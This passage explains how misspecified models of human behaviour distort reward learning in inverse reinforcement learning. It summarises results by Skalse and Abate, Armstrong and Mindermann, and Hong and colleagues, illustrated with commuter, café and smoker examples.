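People depart from the learner's behavioural model by holding false beliefs, planning badly, acting from habit, and taking more care over some choices than others. The model is misspecified if no combination of its reward functions and parameter values describes how the person chooses. Skalse doubts that anyone could remove all misspecification, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

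As data accumulate, a maximum-likelihood learner with a wrong model still converges to the reward whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the person's behaviour. Its standard error falls as 1/√n, even though that reward can be far from the true one.

### More data and the wrong ranking

Suppose the commuter prefers route A by 1 and chooses her route with β = 1, so she takes A on 73.1% of days. At noon she chooses between a healthy lunch and fast food. She cares more about this, and the healthy lunch is worth 2 more to her. But she is hungry and in a hurry, so her β at lunch is only 1/3, and she picks the healthy lunch with probability

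1 / (1 + e^(−2/3)) ≈ 0.661

A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices infers a preference of 1 for route A and 0.67 for the healthy lunch, so it wrongly ranks the route as mattering more to her. After 100 days of both choices, the learner has about an 86% chance of getting the ranking wrong. This rises to 98% after 400 days and over 99.9% after 1,000.

The mistake does no harm while the two choices are separate, because the learner still picks the better route and the better lunch. But suppose one day only fast food is available along route A and only healthy food along route B. Route B is better for her by 1, but the learner sends her along A.

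If she were equally careless about both choices, with β = 1/3, the estimates would be 0.33 and 0.67, which are too low but in the right order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a learner assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator orders all policies correctly even if its β is wrong, provided the demonstrator's true β is the same in every state. They also prove that no other error in the behavioural model is guaranteed to preserve the ordering.

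A learner can also be wrong about which options were available. If roadworks close route A on half of all days and the learner doesn't know, it sees her take A only 37% of the time and infers that she prefers B by 0.55. Skalse cites a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that such errors can be catastrophic.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

An obvious remedy is to infer the behavioural model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. The learner knows her policy π exactly, in every state, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. The argument has five steps:

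1. Every reward function fits. For any R there is a planner that turns it into π, such as one that ignores R and always returns π.
2. The learner therefore can't rule out large losses. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret is 2, and the safest policy, a coin flip, can still lose 1.
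3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude absurd ones. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because they need only π and a few extra lines of code. One describes a person who wants nothing and follows π regardless. Another describes a person whose only desire is to do whatever π prescribes.
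4. Simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite either. Reversing the sign of R and having the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code.
5. A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

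Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 1, 3 and 4, assuming a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, and take step 2 from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Step 5 is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. The conclusion doesn't depend on step 5, because a learner is already useless if it can't tell what someone wants from what she wants to avoid.

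Even a small difference in code length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But the size of such a difference, and even which explanation is shorter, can depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time as part of complexity, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Neither change solves the problem, because other absurd pairs of planner and reward meet the new requirements.

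Watching the person in more environments does not help here, although it resolved several earlier ambiguities. The policy π already specifies what she does in every situation, and every fitting pair produces π.

Suppose a smoker would keep smoking even if someone offered him a treatment that always worked. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and convinced that he would soon relapse. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation we could put him in, but a system meant to help him might offer him cigarettes if he values smoking and shouldn't if he is addicted.

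### Evidence from outside the behaviour

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Designers could give a learner the same assumptions, but choosing them is not purely technical, because judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

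Another reply is to look at how the person reaches her decisions. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a very confident bet from Bob. She may want to win the money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when that chance was high or when it was low. We would need to know what the program's variables stood for, and the equivalent is much harder to establish for a human brain.

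Partial knowledge of a person's biases can also help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared learners that were given a simulated person's type of irrationality with learners that always modeled the person as soft-optimal. The wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A learner that models her as having considered both infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

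Learning the biases from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

### How much error a small mistake can cause

Since some misspecification will always remain, we need to know how much it affects the learned reward. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse asks whether the error in the reward is roughly proportional to the error in the behavioural model. If it is, IRL may be a feasible way to learn human preferences. If it isn't, he thinks we should probably give up on it.

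Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an exact condition. They measure error by the STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 for the same ordering of policies to 1 for the opposite ordering. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Suppose the learner assumes a behavioural model f but the person follows g. They call f ε-robust to g if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one, f would be this accurate if it were correct, and f can explain every policy that g produces.

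For soft-optimal models, f is ε-robust to g if and only if, for every true reward, the person behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward within ε of it. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the commuter, but she chooses as if the second were worth 1.2. The error is then 0.06. But if she overrates the second route by 0.2 however much the routes are worth, the model fails the condition for small ε, because with true rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 she would act as if the second route were the best, and the error would be 0.42.

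Even when the optimal-demonstrator model is correct, it leaves too much of the reward undetermined. As a result, when ε is small, the model is not robust to any misspecification, except in the simplest problem, which has one state and two actions.

The soft-optimal model can be much less accurate and still work if the learner only needs the best policy for the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the learner finds this policy if, in every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The commuter meets this condition for routes and lunches, so the learner picks the right route and the right lunch.

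### Small changes in behaviour and in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that when a person always behaves almost as the model predicts, the learned reward is sure to be almost right only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. Soft-optimal models don't meet this requirement. A commuter who prefers A by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 takes A 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference.

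Excluding rewards with small entries doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the entries large even when the options differ very little in value. In the café example with γ = 0.9, if the road to the café is worth 9 and the road onwards is worth −10, the detour is worth exactly 0. The direct road is then better than the detour if it is worth 0.01 and worse if it is worth −0.01.

The people in these examples hardly care which option they get, so the mistakes do them little harm. A learner could rule out such cases if it knew that something substantial was at stake. If it knew that the commuter preferred one of the routes by at least 0.5, her behaviour would have to change by 24 percentage points before the learner inferred the wrong preference.

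The result about the discount factor γ is more worrying, because estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. However small the error in γ, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. This holds for any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal and soft-optimal ones.

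The café example shows how this happens. Suppose the commuter's rewards are 5 for the direct road, −1 for the road to the café and 6 for the road onwards, and that her γ is 0.89. With β = 1, her log-odds of taking the detour are −1 + 0.89 × 6 − 5 = −0.66. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 accepts any rewards that satisfy

R(to café) + 0.9 R(from café) − R(direct) = −0.66

If someone then plans with these rewards and her real γ, the advantage of the detour is

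−0.66 − 0.01 R(from café)

The rewards 5, 88.94 and −94 fit her behaviour perfectly, but they make the detour better by 0.28 when it is really worse by 0.66. The preference reverses only if the inferred reward for the road from the café is below −66. If the learner knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the detour's inferred advantage would stay between −0.76 and −0.56. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set has to contain the true reward.

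They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities. The cause is the ambiguity described earlier for rewards that depend on the next state. Large rewards that cancel out under one set of probabilities no longer cancel out under another.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence from the person's choices to the model's predictions, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person who chooses almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared distance is more than half the largest possible value.

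In this construction, the person deviates from the model only if she has one particular reward. She is then slightly more likely than the model predicts to take actions within tiny intervals around those in the dataset. The bias therefore depends on which actions the learner observed. Her total probability of acting within these intervals is very small, so she would rarely produce such a dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

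Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 in every direction. The expected squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true choices ‖ model's predictions)]

where the KL divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits and uses her true reward. The bound leaves out sampling error, because they assume that the correct model would recover θ* from the same data.

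With unlimited data, the learner minimises its expected prediction loss. The loss at θ* exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence and, because of the curvature, by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the commuter prefers A by 1 with β = 0.8, while the learner assumes β = 1 and knows that θ lies between −3 and 3. Then c is 0.045 and the KL divergence is 0.0042, so the squared error is at most 0.18. The estimate converges to 0.8, so the actual squared error is 0.04.

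Strong concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it doesn't become more attractive again. Some ordinary tasks violate this. In a small grid described by Hong and colleagues, going up is optimal when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Strong concavity also can't hold for choices between two options if more than one parameter is unknown. The short proof needs only a weaker condition, enough curvature on average over the states.

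Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error in terms of the error in γ, but this bound can be very loose. In the café example, when γ is off by 0.01, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 22, but the actual divergence is about 0.0004.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their conclusion on three 8 × 4 grids. The goal was worth 3, a closer stopping point was worth 1, and there were lava cells to avoid. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance, and others were too short-sighted. The learner's model of the demonstrator included neither bias, and the learner inferred the value of the goal from a given range of 1 to 4. In all three grids, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred value.

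The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines moved the craft sideways, and others were still learning the game.

For a test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of behavioural models ranging from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the players' behaviour, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

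This is decent evidence that common biases don't behave like the worst-case construction. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so the learner couldn't fit a bias by inferring large rewards that cancel out. The experiments didn't test the problem that Skalse and Abate identified.

### How the two results fit together

The café example is consistent with both results. If the learner knows the rewards for the direct road and the road to the café, it has to infer only the reward for the road onwards. If it assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.89, it infers 5.93 instead of 6, which is a small error. If all three rewards are unknown, the learner can infer rewards of 5, 88.94 and −94 under the same mistaken assumption. Strong concavity rules out the second case, because the curvature there is zero in the direction of potential shaping.

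The two papers also measure error differently. When the differences in reward are tiny, reversing a preference produces a tiny squared error but the largest possible STARC distance. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward and it is unclear how often strong concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and show that concavity can fail.

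Proportional error can still be harmful if the model's error is large. In the routes and lunches example, with equal numbers of observations and both preferences known to lie between −3 and 3, the short proof limits the total squared error to 7.3. The actual error of 1.8 is well within this limit but still reverses the ranking.

### Whether a learner could notice

A natural check is whether the learned reward predicts new behaviour. In the lunch example, the learner would pass, since its predictions of 73.1% for route A and 66.1% for the healthy lunch are exactly right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 bound, which allows for misspecification, includes a term for how badly the best model fits, but that term would be zero here.

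Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward function. A misspecified model of human choice therefore never shows up as a poor fit if the reward is flexible enough.

Restricting the reward makes some errors detectable. Suppose the learner assumes that the values of the route and the lunch add up, and observes the commuter on days when she must choose between route A with fast food and route B with a healthy lunch. It predicts that she will choose B 42% of the time. If she makes this choice with β = 1/3, she chooses B 58% of the time. After about 35 such days, the 16-point gap would be twice its standard error.

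The learner could then detect an error but not identify its cause. Her β might differ between choices, or she might enjoy a healthy lunch more after taking route B. To find out, a researcher could measure her β at noon by offering her options whose value to her is already known, such as small sums of money. This assumes that her β is the same for money as for lunch.

Real people do fail such tests. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models. But passing a test is weak evidence that the reward is right, because no behavioural test can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour everywhere, as with the smoker. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".
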